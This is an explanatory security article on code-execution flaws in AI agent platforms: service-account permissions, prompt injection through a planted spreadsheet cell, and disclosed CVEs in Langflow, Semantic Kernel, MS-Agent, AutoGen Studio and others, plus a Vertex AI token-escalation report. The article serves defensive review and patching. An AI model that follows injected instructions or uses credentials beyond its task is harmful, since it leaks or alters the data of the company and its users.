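# Code execution flaws in AI agent platforms: permissions, severity ratings, disclosure and patching

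## How AI agents run code and whose permissions they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool may search a database, send a message or run code the model has just written. Developers usually build agents on an agent framework, a software library or platform such as Langflow, Semantic Kernel or CrewAI, which passes text to the model, interprets the reply and calls the tools. The code runs in an execution environment, which may be a process, a container (a package of software isolated from others on the same machine) or a virtual machine. To work on a company's data, the code also needs access permission, which the company grants through one of its own accounts.

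To do harm through an AI agent, an attacker has to get code running, and that code needs permission to do something harmful. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, treats these as separate problems. Its Top 10 for agentic applications has one entry for unexpected code execution and another for identity and privilege abuse (OWASP, 2025).

### One request, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a data-analysis agent for its staff. An analyst who covers the northern region uploads a spreadsheet of orders from a supplier and asks how the orders compare with the company's forecast. The forecast is in a cloud storage bucket (a named container for files) that holds the forecasts for every region.

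The framework sends the model the analyst's question, some of the spreadsheet's contents and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a short Python program that loads the spreadsheet, fetches the forecast and compares the two. The framework passes the program to the execution environment, which runs it without anyone at the retailer reading it first. The output goes back to the model, which either corrects the program and tries again or writes the answer the analyst sees.

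The bucket is private, so the program fetches the forecast as a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. (Amazon Web Services, or AWS, calls the agent's service account an execution role.) To act as that account, the program needs an access token, a temporary credential that works for whoever holds it. It gets the token from the metadata service, an internal address that gives code on a cloud machine the credentials of the service account attached to that machine. The program sends the token with its request, and the storage service checks whether the service account, not the analyst, may read the file.

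All of this is documented and intended. Google Cloud publishes instructions for requesting a token manually, but its standard libraries normally do it automatically, so the model's program may not mention credentials at all. The token in Google's sample response lasts just under an hour. By default, a token carries every scope specified for the machine's account. A scope limits which services the token can be used with. Scopes are separate from the account's permissions, and a request must be allowed by both.

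Similar products are on sale. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes a tool that lets agents write, run and debug Python, JavaScript or TypeScript in a container. The tool handles CSV and Excel files and accepts uploads of up to 5 gigabytes through cloud storage. Sessions last 15 minutes by default and can run for up to eight hours.

### Four identities with different permissions

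| Identity | In the example | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst | Question the agent, upload files, open the northern forecast |
| Developer who deploys the agent | An engineer at the retailer | Choose the execution environment and its network access, attach a service account |
| The agent's service account | The account that the Python program acts as | Read every region's forecast, write results to the bucket |
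| Cloud provider | AWS or Google | Run the machines and the metadata service, act in the customer's project through accounts of its own |

In daily use, the most important gap is between the analyst's permissions and the service account's. She may open only the northern forecast, but the account can read all of them. If she asks the agent about the southern region, the program will fetch that forecast too, unless the developer has added a separate check. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the same pattern in company-wide coding assistants. When an employee with no access to a repository asks for its contents, the agent retrieves them with its own broader credentials, without any malfunction in the software.

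According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the execution role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. This rule is easy to follow when all the users have the same rights. But if the retailer has five analysts who can each see only one region, a single role that follows the rule couldn't read any of the regional forecasts, because no forecast is open to all five. The developer then has to run separate agents or have the agent act with each user's own permissions. Many developers will be tempted to give one account access to everything instead.

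The developer's own permissions also matter because they determine which service accounts the developer can attach to a machine. An engineer who has no right to open the forecasts may still be able to attach an account that does. In Google's system, attaching an account requires a separate permission, which an administrator grants on the service account. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* states that applications on the machine can access whatever the attached account can.

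Cloud providers also keep accounts that act for the customer. Google calls the ones it creates and manages "service agents". According to Google Cloud, its Agent Platform generally acts through these accounts for training and prediction jobs, and the default service agent can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Customers can easily overlook service agents because Google Cloud creates them outside the customer's project and omits them from its permissions page unless the customer ticks a box to include them.

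With so many identities involved, it can be hard to tell afterwards who did what. Google now offers per-agent identities as an alternative to service accounts. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. Each token is also tied to its intended environment, so trying to use a stolen token elsewhere produces an error. This offers less protection against hostile code inside that environment, where the token still works.

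On a personal computer, the arrangement is simpler and arguably worse. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines, run with the full privileges of whoever starts them. Those privileges cover the user's files, browser and stored passwords.

### Why running code is not itself the problem

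In most software, letting an outsider run code is a serious flaw. A payroll website, for example, has no reason to run programs that its visitors supply. Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a system. It is called remote code execution (RCE) when the attacker does it over a network.

The retailer's agent, by contrast, is designed to run newly written programs whose contents depend on what the analyst types and uploads. She could have it run a program that lists every file in the execution environment. She would then have run code more or less of her choice, but this would do no harm provided that the environment gives her nothing she could not already see. So for an agent like this, the useful questions are who controls the code and what permissions it runs with.

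Someone other than the analyst can take control of the agent through the spreadsheet. Suppose the supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's email, has typed an instruction into one cell to gather all the regional forecasts and send them to an outside address. A human would find this odd and ignore it. But the model receives the cell as text alongside the analyst's question, and it may write a program that carries out the instruction, so the attacker doesn't have to write any code. This is called prompt injection, where the model follows text placed in an agent's input as if it were an instruction from its user.

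Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can fully remove this weakness. Developers can train models to prioritize real instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

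Goel's small experiment gives some idea of how the two questions differ in practice. He built an agent on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave it five tools, and ran four scenarios ten times each without defences and ten times with simple ones. When files in a code repository contained planted instructions, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs, and filtering the content reduced that only to five. In another scenario, secrets were stored in environment variables, which are named values that programs in the environment can read. The agent exposed them in all ten runs, but in none after Goel cleaned the environment. Ten runs of an artificial task on one model are weak evidence of how often real agents fail, and the two scenarios involved different tasks. The difference is still to be expected, because a filter has to recognise hostile text every time, while cleaning the environment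 removes the secrets themselves.

The supplier's sentence can do damage because the agent has access to the bucket, which the supplier lacks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a caller with fewer permissions gets it to use its own on the caller's behalf. The problem is older than language models. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a company that monitors many customers' cloud accounts, using a role name that each customer provides. If one customer provides the name of another customer's role, the company will unwittingly open the wrong account. The company can prevent this by assigning each customer a unique identifier and including it in every request, so that a request made for the wrong customer fails.

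That remedy works because the company knows which customer sent each request. The retailer's agent has no equally reliable record of whether a line in the model's program came from the analyst or from cell 40 of the spreadsheet. This is why the NCSC suggests viewing prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The agent can also be a confused deputy without injected text, as it is when the analyst requests the southern forecast.

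### Sandboxes and least privilege

The retailer may not always know who controls the code, but it can limit the code's reach, which is everything the code can read, change or run with the credentials and network access it has. One way to do this is to run the code in a sandbox, an execution environment built to isolate code from the host, the network or other users. In the example, a good sandbox would stop the Python program from reading another analyst's uploads or tampering with the host.

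If a sandbox has a service account attached, code inside it can still use that account's permissions. AWS supplies a ready-made code interpreter with the most restrictive settings, but developers can also create their own and choose its network mode and execution role. The retailer's developer needs a custom one because the agent has to fetch forecasts. AWS warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can then get the role's credentials from the metadata service, whichever network mode the developer chose. Cutting off internet access makes it harder to send stolen forecasts out, but the program can still read them, or overwrite them if the role allows it.

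Under the rule of least privilege, a role gets only the permissions its task needs. AWS's sample policy lets the role only read and write objects in one named bucket. That is far narrower than access to all of a company's storage, but it can still be broader than the task requires. In AWS's *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role*, the agent downloads a script from a bucket, runs it, and saves the result in a folder of the same bucket. Because the role can write anywhere in that bucket, hostile code in one session could replace the script that the next session downloads and runs. The job needs permission only to read the script and write to the results folder.

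### Three things people call a vulnerability

Suppose the southern forecast has leaked, and the retailer's security team reports "a vulnerability in the agent". That phrase could refer to several problems, which different people would have to fix.

The flaw could be a coding error. For example, the framework might build a command from an uploaded file's name without checking it, so an attacker could run code by choosing the right name, without deceiving the model. Or the framework might check permissions only after it has carried out the action. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, regard such errors as ordinary software faults that matter more because of the agent's authority. Their collection covers only one project, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for agents in general. Fixing a coding error requires a corrected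 version from whoever maintains the software.

The problem could also be an unsafe default, where the code works as intended but the product ships with risky settings. A framework might run the model's programs outside any sandbox until someone turns one on, or a platform might attach a powerful account to the agent unless the developer picks another. Google, for instance, automatically creates default service accounts when a customer enables certain services, and it lists the Compute Engine and App Engine defaults as examples of highly privileged accounts. The vendor can change a default for future customers, and existing customers can override it without waiting for the vendor.

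Or the customer may have granted too much access. If the retailer's engineer attached an account that can read the whole company's storage because a narrower one kept producing errors, no software update will help, and the retailer has to change the permission. Goel thinks many of the risks in cloud agents come from over-privileged tools and inherited credentials like these, more than from new software flaws. One incident can easily combine all of these causes, as when a coding error lets an attacker in and a broad permission increases how much they can take.

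The distinction also affects whether the problem gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a unique number for one known vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The coding errors described above clearly fit this definition. Insecure defaults should generally count, especially if they are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable, but the rules allow an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. Well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the default settings should not count, which would normally exclude the engineer's overly broad grant. Under the rules, deciding whether a default counts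 can require judgement, and disputes are expected.

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities write the records. Many are software vendors covering their own products; others are open-source projects, researchers, national response teams or bug bounty companies. The authority whose scope best fits the product, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vendor has no numbering authority, MITRE, the US non-profit that helps run the programme, typically assigns the number and publishes the record. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw, give its type or cause if known, and link to at least one public source. It should also list the fixed versions, and it may include a severity score. If every affected product exists only as a service on the provider's own machines, the record must include a tag for this, so customers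 can tell that the provider has to install the fix.

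## Finding where untrusted input becomes running code

A company can look for coding errors in its agent without waiting for a CVE record. Many agent frameworks are open source, so its engineers can read the code that handles each input and see where the input ends up.

The reviewer first lists everything that enters the system: users' messages, uploaded files, web pages the agent opens, replies from tools, saved memory, and requests to any network address where the framework listens. They then follow each input through the code to see whether it reaches an operation that could run it, such as one that evaluates text as code, builds an operating system command, or loads a stored object that contains instructions. For each route, the reviewer records who can send the input and whether sending it requires a login.

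To work out what to look for in OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues examined each point where outside data enters a more privileged part of the program. At each point, they asked what an attacker could control, what privileged operation came next, and which component stood between the two. The reviewer then knows to read that component's code.

For the retailer's agent, the record might begin like this:

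| Input | Who can send it | Login needed | Where it could become running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the agent | Any analyst | Yes | The program the model writes, or any tool the model calls |
| Supplier's spreadsheet | The supplier, or whoever controls its email | No | The same places, plus the library that opens the file |
| Request to the framework's web server | Anyone who can reach the server | Varies by address | Features that build or test agents |
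| Connection from the same machine | Any program on it, including a browser the agent controls | Often no | Services that start tools |
| Saved session | Anyone who can write to the session store | Storage credentials | The function that reloads the session |

The login column is easy to get wrong. A reviewer might write "yes" because an analyst has to log in to upload the spreadsheet, but the supplier who wrote its contents never logged in. The answer can also depend on how the company has set up the product. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reported flaws that let outsiders run commands without a login in two deployment modes of the AI platform Paperclip.

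### A web endpoint that runs submitted code

Langflow is a tool for building agents and workflows, which it calls flows, out of connected nodes. A node can contain Python code, so the Langflow server has to run code to build a flow. That is fine when the code comes from a logged-in developer, but two flaws let other people supply it.

The earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests from other programs) that checked whether code was valid. Checking the code involved running it, and the endpoint didn't require a login. The maintainers fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

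CVE-2026-33017 was in an endpoint that deliberately works without a login, so that visitors can use public flows such as demo chatbots. According to the advisory *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), as copied in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, a request to this endpoint could include its own flow data. The server would use that data instead of the flow in its database, and would run any Python code in the data without a sandbox. Some of the code ran while the server was still building the flow, so the attacker didn't need the flow to start.

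The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow. A shared link could reveal one, and under Langflow's default settings, anyone could get an administrator's token without a password and create a public flow. The attacker's code had all the privileges of the server process, so it could read the server's environment variables, which may hold database passwords and cloud tokens.

Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) lists this flaw at 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities eight days after the advisory appeared.

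Requiring a login, which fixed the earlier flaw, would have broken public flows. The advisory instead recommended removing the option to send flow data, so that visitors can run only what the owner has stored. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and its entry, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable. OSV's copy of the advisory lists affected versions only up to 1.8.1, so a company that checked only that copy could have wrongly concluded that 1.8.2 was safe.

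Tracing input forwards from Langflow's code-checking endpoint would have revealed only the earlier flaw. A reviewer would have done better to start from each place where Langflow runs text as code and work back to every endpoint that leads there. Comparing similar endpoints also helps. Langflow had two endpoints for building flows, only one of which required a logged-in user, and a reviewer who compared them would have had to ask why both accepted the same data.

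### Model output that becomes code

In the Langflow attacks, the attacker sends code straight to the server. Attackers can also get code into a system through the model, as Microsoft (2026) showed with two flaws its researchers found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework.

To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool and gives it "Paris" as the city. The framework pasted this value into a Python expression that compares it with each hotel's city, and ran it. If the value contained characters that ended the quoted text early, whatever followed became part of the code. With a single prompt, the researchers opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something else.

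Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and written a validator that accepted only one kind of expression, rejected any that contained names from a list of dangerous ones, and ran the rest without Python's built-in functions. These defenses fell short because an expression of the permitted kind can still contain harmful code, and the list lacked several names that the researchers needed. Removing the built-in functions didn't help much, since Python code can start from an ordinary value and reach the interpreter's internals. Python offers so many routes to the same function that a list of forbidden names will probably always miss some.

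The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw. Its new validator relies mainly on a list of what an expression may contain, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few safe functions, and the expression can refer by name only to the record being examined. The validator also blocks a list of forbidden attributes as an extra layer. But a search for hotels in one city only needs to compare two values, which ordinary code can do without evaluating any text.

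The CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, gives it 9.9 in *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), assuming the attacker first needs a low level of access to the system. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw can score 10 only if the attacker needs no prior access.

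The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let code reach the host without passing through an evaluator there. A Semantic Kernel plugin runs the model's Python programs in a cloud sandbox, and helper functions on the host copy files in and out. In the .NET version of the framework, developers had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool that the model could call. The caller could choose where on the host to save the file. Injected text could therefore get the model to write a script in the sandbox and save it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in.

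The sandbox isolated the code while it ran, but the agent could transfer the file out. Reviewers therefore need to check every function the framework offers to the model, including helpers that seem routine. Any function that writes files belongs on the list of dangerous operations unless the program restricts where it can write. In the other direction, the upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions would copy any file on the host, including stored keys, into the sandbox.

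The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0 by removing the mark that let the model call the download helper. They also added a check on the destination folder for developers who call the helper from their own code. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* lists a severity score of 9.9. Microsoft tells users to treat any .NET version before 1.71.0 as vulnerable, while the summary in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) names only applications that use the plugin. Microsoft's test is easier to apply because nobody has to find out which teams use the plugin.

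### Shell commands behind a filter

Many agents can run commands through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands for an operating system. Developers often add a filter to block dangerous commands before they reach the shell.

MS-Agent, an open-source framework from ModelScope, checks each command against a denylist of forbidden patterns. Because there are many ways to write the same shell command, an attacker can look for one that matches none of the patterns. In CVE-2026-2256, the attacker puts such a command in a document or code that a user asks the agent to analyse. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that the command runs with the privileges of the MS-Agent process. SecurityWeek reported that MS-Agent applied six layers of validation before running a command, but adding layers to a weak method didn't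 prevent the attack.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22697 · Modelscope · Modelscope Ms-Agent* (2026) scores the flaw at only 6.5. That score assumes a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability, which is hard to reconcile with the same entry's warning about "full system compromise". The CERT Coordination Center, which mediates between researchers and vendors, contacted ModelScope in January 2026 and had received neither a patch nor a statement by 2 March. It advised users to let the agent read only content they trust or have checked, and to run it in a sandbox or with minimal permissions. It also suggested replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist, which permits only listed commands.

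A narrower gap caused CVE-2026-113663 in ag2, another open-source framework. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), the filter failed to block line-break characters, which a shell can treat as the end of one command and the start of another. An attacker needs a low level of access to exploit the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8. Version 1.1.1 of ag2 fixes it, but OffSeq also lists affected versions of a package named autogen and gives no fixed version for that package. Weak filters seem to be common. A survey described in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) found that attackers could get past the filters in all but one of the agents it covered.

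Allowlists are usually safer, but they can fail for much the same reason. Network-AI, which coordinates several agents, checked each command against a list of permitted patterns and then passed the whole line to a shell. The check treated the line as one command, but the shell could run several commands from it, so an attacker could add a forbidden command to a permitted one. Averlon's *CVE-2026-54051* gives this flaw a score of 10. OpenClaw had a related bug, CVE-2026-53866, with a score of 8.1. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, commands written in certain forms could miss the allowlist check because of how the program parsed them.

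Network-AI's maintainers fixed their flaw in version 5.9.1 by no longer using a shell. The program now starts the permitted command directly and passes its arguments as separate items, so nothing reinterprets them as further commands. Programmers use the same remedy against SQL injection. It works here because an operating system, unlike a language model, has a separate channel for data, which a framework can use even when a model supplies the arguments. The maintainers also tightened the check to reject special shell characters outside quotation marks. The reviewer still has to check what the permitted program can do with its arguments, since some programs can start others.

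### A local service that trusts its own machine

Programs on the same computer can exchange data through an internal address called localhost. Developers often don't require a login for services on localhost because other computers can't connect to them directly. An agent that browses the web can undermine this protection because it brings outside content onto the machine.

In June, Microsoft (2026) described such a case in AutoGen Studio, a tool for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. A development version included a local service that started tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Three weaknesses together let a web page start any program on the developer's machine.

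The service accepted only connections that appeared to come from localhost. According to Microsoft, this would stop a hostile page in the developer's own browser, but a page in the browser that the agent controlled could pass the check. Microsoft attributes the difference to the agent's browser running on the same machine, but the developer's browser runs there too, so this doesn't fully explain it. AutoGen Studio's login system also skipped this service, which was expected to do its own checks but didn't, so turning on logins for the rest of the product didn't protect it. The service then ran whatever program the connection request named, without checking that it was an MCP server.

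To test the attack, the researchers wrote a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a page they controlled. The agent opened the page as it normally would, and within seconds the calculator launched on the developer's desktop. The attack required no other action from the agent.

The flaw exposed only the few developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code during a limited period, because the releases on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, never included the service. The maintainers changed the service so that the server stores the start-up details in a separate step and a connection can supply only an identifier for them. AutoGen Studio's login checks now cover the service too. Microsoft also recommends that anyone building on AutoGen use a list of permitted programs and run the agent's browser under a separate user account or in a container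 or virtual machine.

### Stored objects and settings that contain commands

Some input does nothing when it arrives and runs only when a program loads it later. For example, an agent framework may save an agent's memory or unfinished work so that the agent can resume. Python's built-in pickle format for saving objects can store instructions for rebuilding an object as well as its data. Python follows those instructions when it loads the file, so anyone who can alter a saved pickle file can run code at the next load.

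Unsafe deserialisation is a flaw in which loading stored data can run code. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that loads a pickled "skill", an add-on from a public marketplace. The skill's code can run during installation, before the user chooses to run the skill. Scanning the object after it loads is too late. The usual fix is to store the information in a data-only format, such as JSON, and rebuild the object with the framework's own code. If the framework has to load pickled files, the company should restrict who can write them, and the reviewer should treat write access to that storage as permission to run code.

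Settings files can also turn untrusted input into running code. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, keeps a configuration file in each repository, and some settings in that file name programs for Git to run. A repository that arrives as a complete folder, such as in a zip file, can include the sender's configuration, although an ordinary clone doesn't copy it. A coding agent may then trigger those programs just by running Git in the folder. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), eight flaws of this kind affected seven coding agents, and four had no patch when the article appeared. A reviewer who lists "source code" as the input could easily miss these flaws, because the configuration file is in the .git folder, which most people never open.

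### An audit of OpenClaw's advisories

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 OpenClaw security advisories, which show how common each class of flaw is in one product, something single cases can't do. They started from the 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and kept those for which they could recover usable copies of the vulnerable code. Of the 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

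They also tested how well two automated tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, find such flaws. Both tools search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The tests used standard rules first, then extra rules written for agents. The table shows CodeQL's results on eight of the largest classes.

| Class of flaw | Advisories | Found with standard rules | Found with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
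| Authorisation bypass | 77 | 9% | 81% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 31 | 16% | 81% |
| Command injection | 30 | 20% | 80% |
| Faulty access control | 21 | 10% | 86% |
| Server-side request forgery (making the agent contact an address the attacker chooses) | 20 | 10% | 80% |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | 0% | 83% |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 13% | 50% |
| Following a file link out of the permitted area | 15 | 20% | 87% |

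Command injection, the class most obviously related to running code, accounts for only about 7% of the 446 advisories. Authorisation bypass, faulty access control and missing authorisation together account for about a quarter. Reviewers who looked only for evaluators and shells would therefore miss many flaws, so it is also worth recording who can send each input.

The researchers wrote their rules using 229 advisories from before 1 April and tested them on 217 later ones. On the later advisories, adding the rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%. The rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, so they seem to generalise beyond the bugs they were based on.

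But the test was generous, because it counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix that flaw. A rule that flags a lot of code will therefore score some hits by luck. When the researchers ran the expanded rule sets on all of OpenClaw's current code, each tool produced about 3,500 findings or more. One person checked 25 findings from each tool, and only 3 in each batch matched the pattern the rule was meant to catch. At that rate, a team would read about eight findings to get one match, which might still be harmless.

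The six matches came from six narrow rules, and none came from the rules that produced the most findings. With only 50 findings checked, the evidence is thin, but a team with limited time could reasonably start with the narrow rules. It should also check denylists by hand for missing entries, because the tool can't distinguish an incomplete list from a complete one.

The study is also limited to flaws that had already been published, and the researchers tested their rules on only one agent, OpenClaw. They expect many of the rules to work on similar agents.

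### Flaws that bypass the model

A reviewer can sort the flaws above by whether they would still work with the agent's model switched off. Both Langflow flaws would, because the attacker sends a request to the web server and the server runs the code. The Semantic Kernel and MS-Agent attacks would fail, because they need the model to pass the attacker's text to a tool.

The Langflow flaws have to be fixed in the code that receives the hostile request, because that request never reaches the model. Companies often filter the model's inputs and outputs, or use a model that is better at refusing suspicious instructions, but neither defense can fix these flaws. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about OpenClaw, that an agent that refuses every dangerous prompt can still be attacked through the software around the model.

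An attacker could plant text that steers an AutoGen Studio agent to a hostile page, and Microsoft thinks its filter, Prompt Shields, might catch that text. But once the page is open, its script connects directly to the local service, and the filter doesn't intercept that connection. If a user has asked the agent to summarize the page, there may be no injected instruction to catch.

Filtering can do more against attacks that work through the model, but it doesn't remove the flaw, and some planted instructions will get through, as they did in Goel's experiment. An attack may also look like an ordinary request. In the hotel example, the model only has to copy an odd-looking city name into a search, and it is designed to turn requests into tool calls. Microsoft blames the framework for trusting the result, and advises developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as if the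 attacker had written it. Its repairs to Semantic Kernel follow this advice and would work whatever the model outputs.

An attack is less reliable if it depends on the model. The Langflow advisory reports success in all six test runs, whereas an injected instruction may work once and then fail. This unreliability matters less if the attacker can keep trying, for example by planting the same text in many documents. A company might use a filter to reduce the risk while it waits for a patch, but it shouldn't close the issue just because the filter blocked the sample attack.

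Academic researchers have paid far more attention to the model than to the code around it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, while only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes. The count probably understates the work on code execution, because a paper on prompt injection may also examine the tool call that follows. Even so, a reviewer looking for examples of code execution flaws will currently find more in maintainers' advisories than in journals.

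## Tracing what the code can reach through the service account

After a reviewer finds a place where an outsider's input can run as code, the next step is to find out what that code could do. On a cloud platform, this depends mostly on the service account, so the company can work it out from the account's permissions and a few settings, without attacking anything.

### How code gets the account's token

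As in the retailer's example, a program gets the account's token by requesting it from the metadata service, and it doesn't need to send a password or key. The cloud provider makes tokens available there once a developer has attached the account to the machine.

A program only has to be running on the right machine to query the metadata server. Google Cloud tells developers that they can't query it directly from their own computers. Checking where a program runs is sensible when a company has chosen every program on the machine. But an agent's machine also runs programs that the model has just written, and the metadata service can't detect whether a supplier's spreadsheet influenced one of them.

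Cloud providers designed it this way because, without a metadata service, developers would often put a key in the program or in the machine's disk image, where anyone who copied the code would get the key too. Google Cloud says its approach lets an application authenticate without embedding secret keys. Tokens also expire, while a stolen key may work until someone revokes it. But expiry doesn't help much while hostile code is still on the machine, because the code can request another token. Google Cloud's metadata server returns a cached token until five minutes before it expires and then supplies a new one.

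Metadata services have some protection against attackers who can't run code on the machine but can get a program there to open a link. Google's sample requests include a special header. The metadata service in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, requires an opening request of a type that a web page normally can't send to another site. Code running on the machine can meet both requirements, since legitimate programs have to.

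### Working out reach and privilege gained

Reach starts with the actions that the account's policy allows. The reviewer keeps those that the token's scopes also allow, on services that the network can contact. To these the reviewer adds whatever the environment itself contains, particularly stored secrets such as passwords for other systems. The privilege an attacker gains is that reach minus what the attacker could already do. In set notation:

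reach = (policy ∩ scopes ∩ network) ∪ stored secrets

privilege gained = reach − what the caller already had

Google gives an example of how an account's roles and a machine's scopes combine. If the account has an administrator role for storage but the machine it is attached to has a read-only storage scope, programs on that machine that use Google's standard tools can read files but can't manage them. If the scope instead covers all of Google Cloud and the account has three narrower roles, programs get only the permissions in those roles.

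A wide scope can therefore be harmless, but setting one may remove the only limit on an account that is too powerful. Google attaches a default account to new virtual machines unless the developer chooses otherwise. In some organisations, this account automatically gets the Editor role, which lets it change most things in a project. Google blocks this automatic grant by default in organisations created after 3 May 2024. The default scopes on a new machine allow only reading from storage and a few routine jobs such as writing logs, so standard tools on the machine can't use most of the Editor role. Google now advises developers to set the wide scope and control access through roles. If a developer sets the wide scope but leaves the Editor role in place, hostile code on the machine may be able to edit much of the project.

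Google calls access scopes a legacy method, and they don't apply to calls made with gRPC, an alternative protocol for contacting its services. A company shouldn't rely on them alone. AWS has no direct equivalent. Access there depends on the role's policies and any restrictions the company has placed on its whole organisation.

An attacker who can read the program's output can also get around the environment's network restrictions by copying the token, which is a short piece of text, and using it from another computer. This can work even if the agent has no internet access, as long as the agent shows the token in its answer. The restrictions prevent this only if the token works nowhere else, as with Google's per-agent identities, or if the company's policies restrict where requests can come from.

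Some permissions let one account act as another. If the agent's account has such a permission, the reviewer has to include everything the other account can reach and check whether that account can act as a third.

For the retailer's agent, the result of the final subtraction depends on the person. The agent's account can read every region's forecast and write to the bucket. An analyst who can already open the northern forecast gains access to the other forecasts and the ability to overwrite files. The supplier starts with no access and gains everything the account can do. If the retailer followed AWS's advice to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke it, the analyst would gain nothing. The supplier would still gain access, because someone with no permissions can influence the agent's code through a spreadsheet.

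### From a viewer's role to a service agent's token

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running AI models and agents. In *Double Agent*, written for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported two ways for a user with very few Vertex AI permissions to obtain a service agent's token.

One way in is through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts customers' agents (called Agent Runtime in Google's newer documentation). A developer writes the agent's tools in Python, and they can contain any code. The deployment software packs the code into a pickle file, uploads it to a storage bucket and installs it on a machine. The researchers updated an existing agent with a currency conversion tool that also contained code to give them remote control of the machine. They then sent the agent a question that made it use the tool, which ran the code.

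Next, they looked for the smallest set of permissions that would allow the attack. Updating an agent uses a bucket for the uploaded file, but the software accepted a public bucket from any account. An attacker could therefore supply the bucket and needed only one permission, `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`.

The machine's metadata service supplied a token for the default account, the Reasoning Engine service agent. With this token, an attacker could read the files in the project's storage buckets, all the chat sessions and the agents' saved memories. The account's permissions cover every operation on memories, so the attacker could presumably also change them and plant text that the model would read in later conversations. Someone who can replace an agent's code can already see what users tell that agent from then on, so the added privilege is access to old conversations, other agents'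 conversations, and files that may have nothing to do with any agent.

The other way requires only read access. Ray is an open-source library for splitting a large computing job among several machines, and Vertex AI can run a Ray cluster for a customer. One machine in the cluster, the head node, coordinates the rest, and Google automatically attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to it. Shparaga and Hasson found that a user who could only list and view clusters still saw a link in Google's web console to an interactive shell on the head node. Clicking it gave the user root access, meaning full control of the machine. The permissions to list and view clusters are both in the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role, which a company might give to anyone who needs to check on a job.

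The service account attached to the head node has a role that includes permissions to obtain access tokens for service accounts and sign data on their behalf, which can let an attacker move from one account to another. The researchers found that the scopes of the token they obtained blocked these operations but allowed reading and writing in several services, including storage buckets, BigQuery and logs. So a supposedly read-only user could use the token to change the company's data, but not to take over more accounts.

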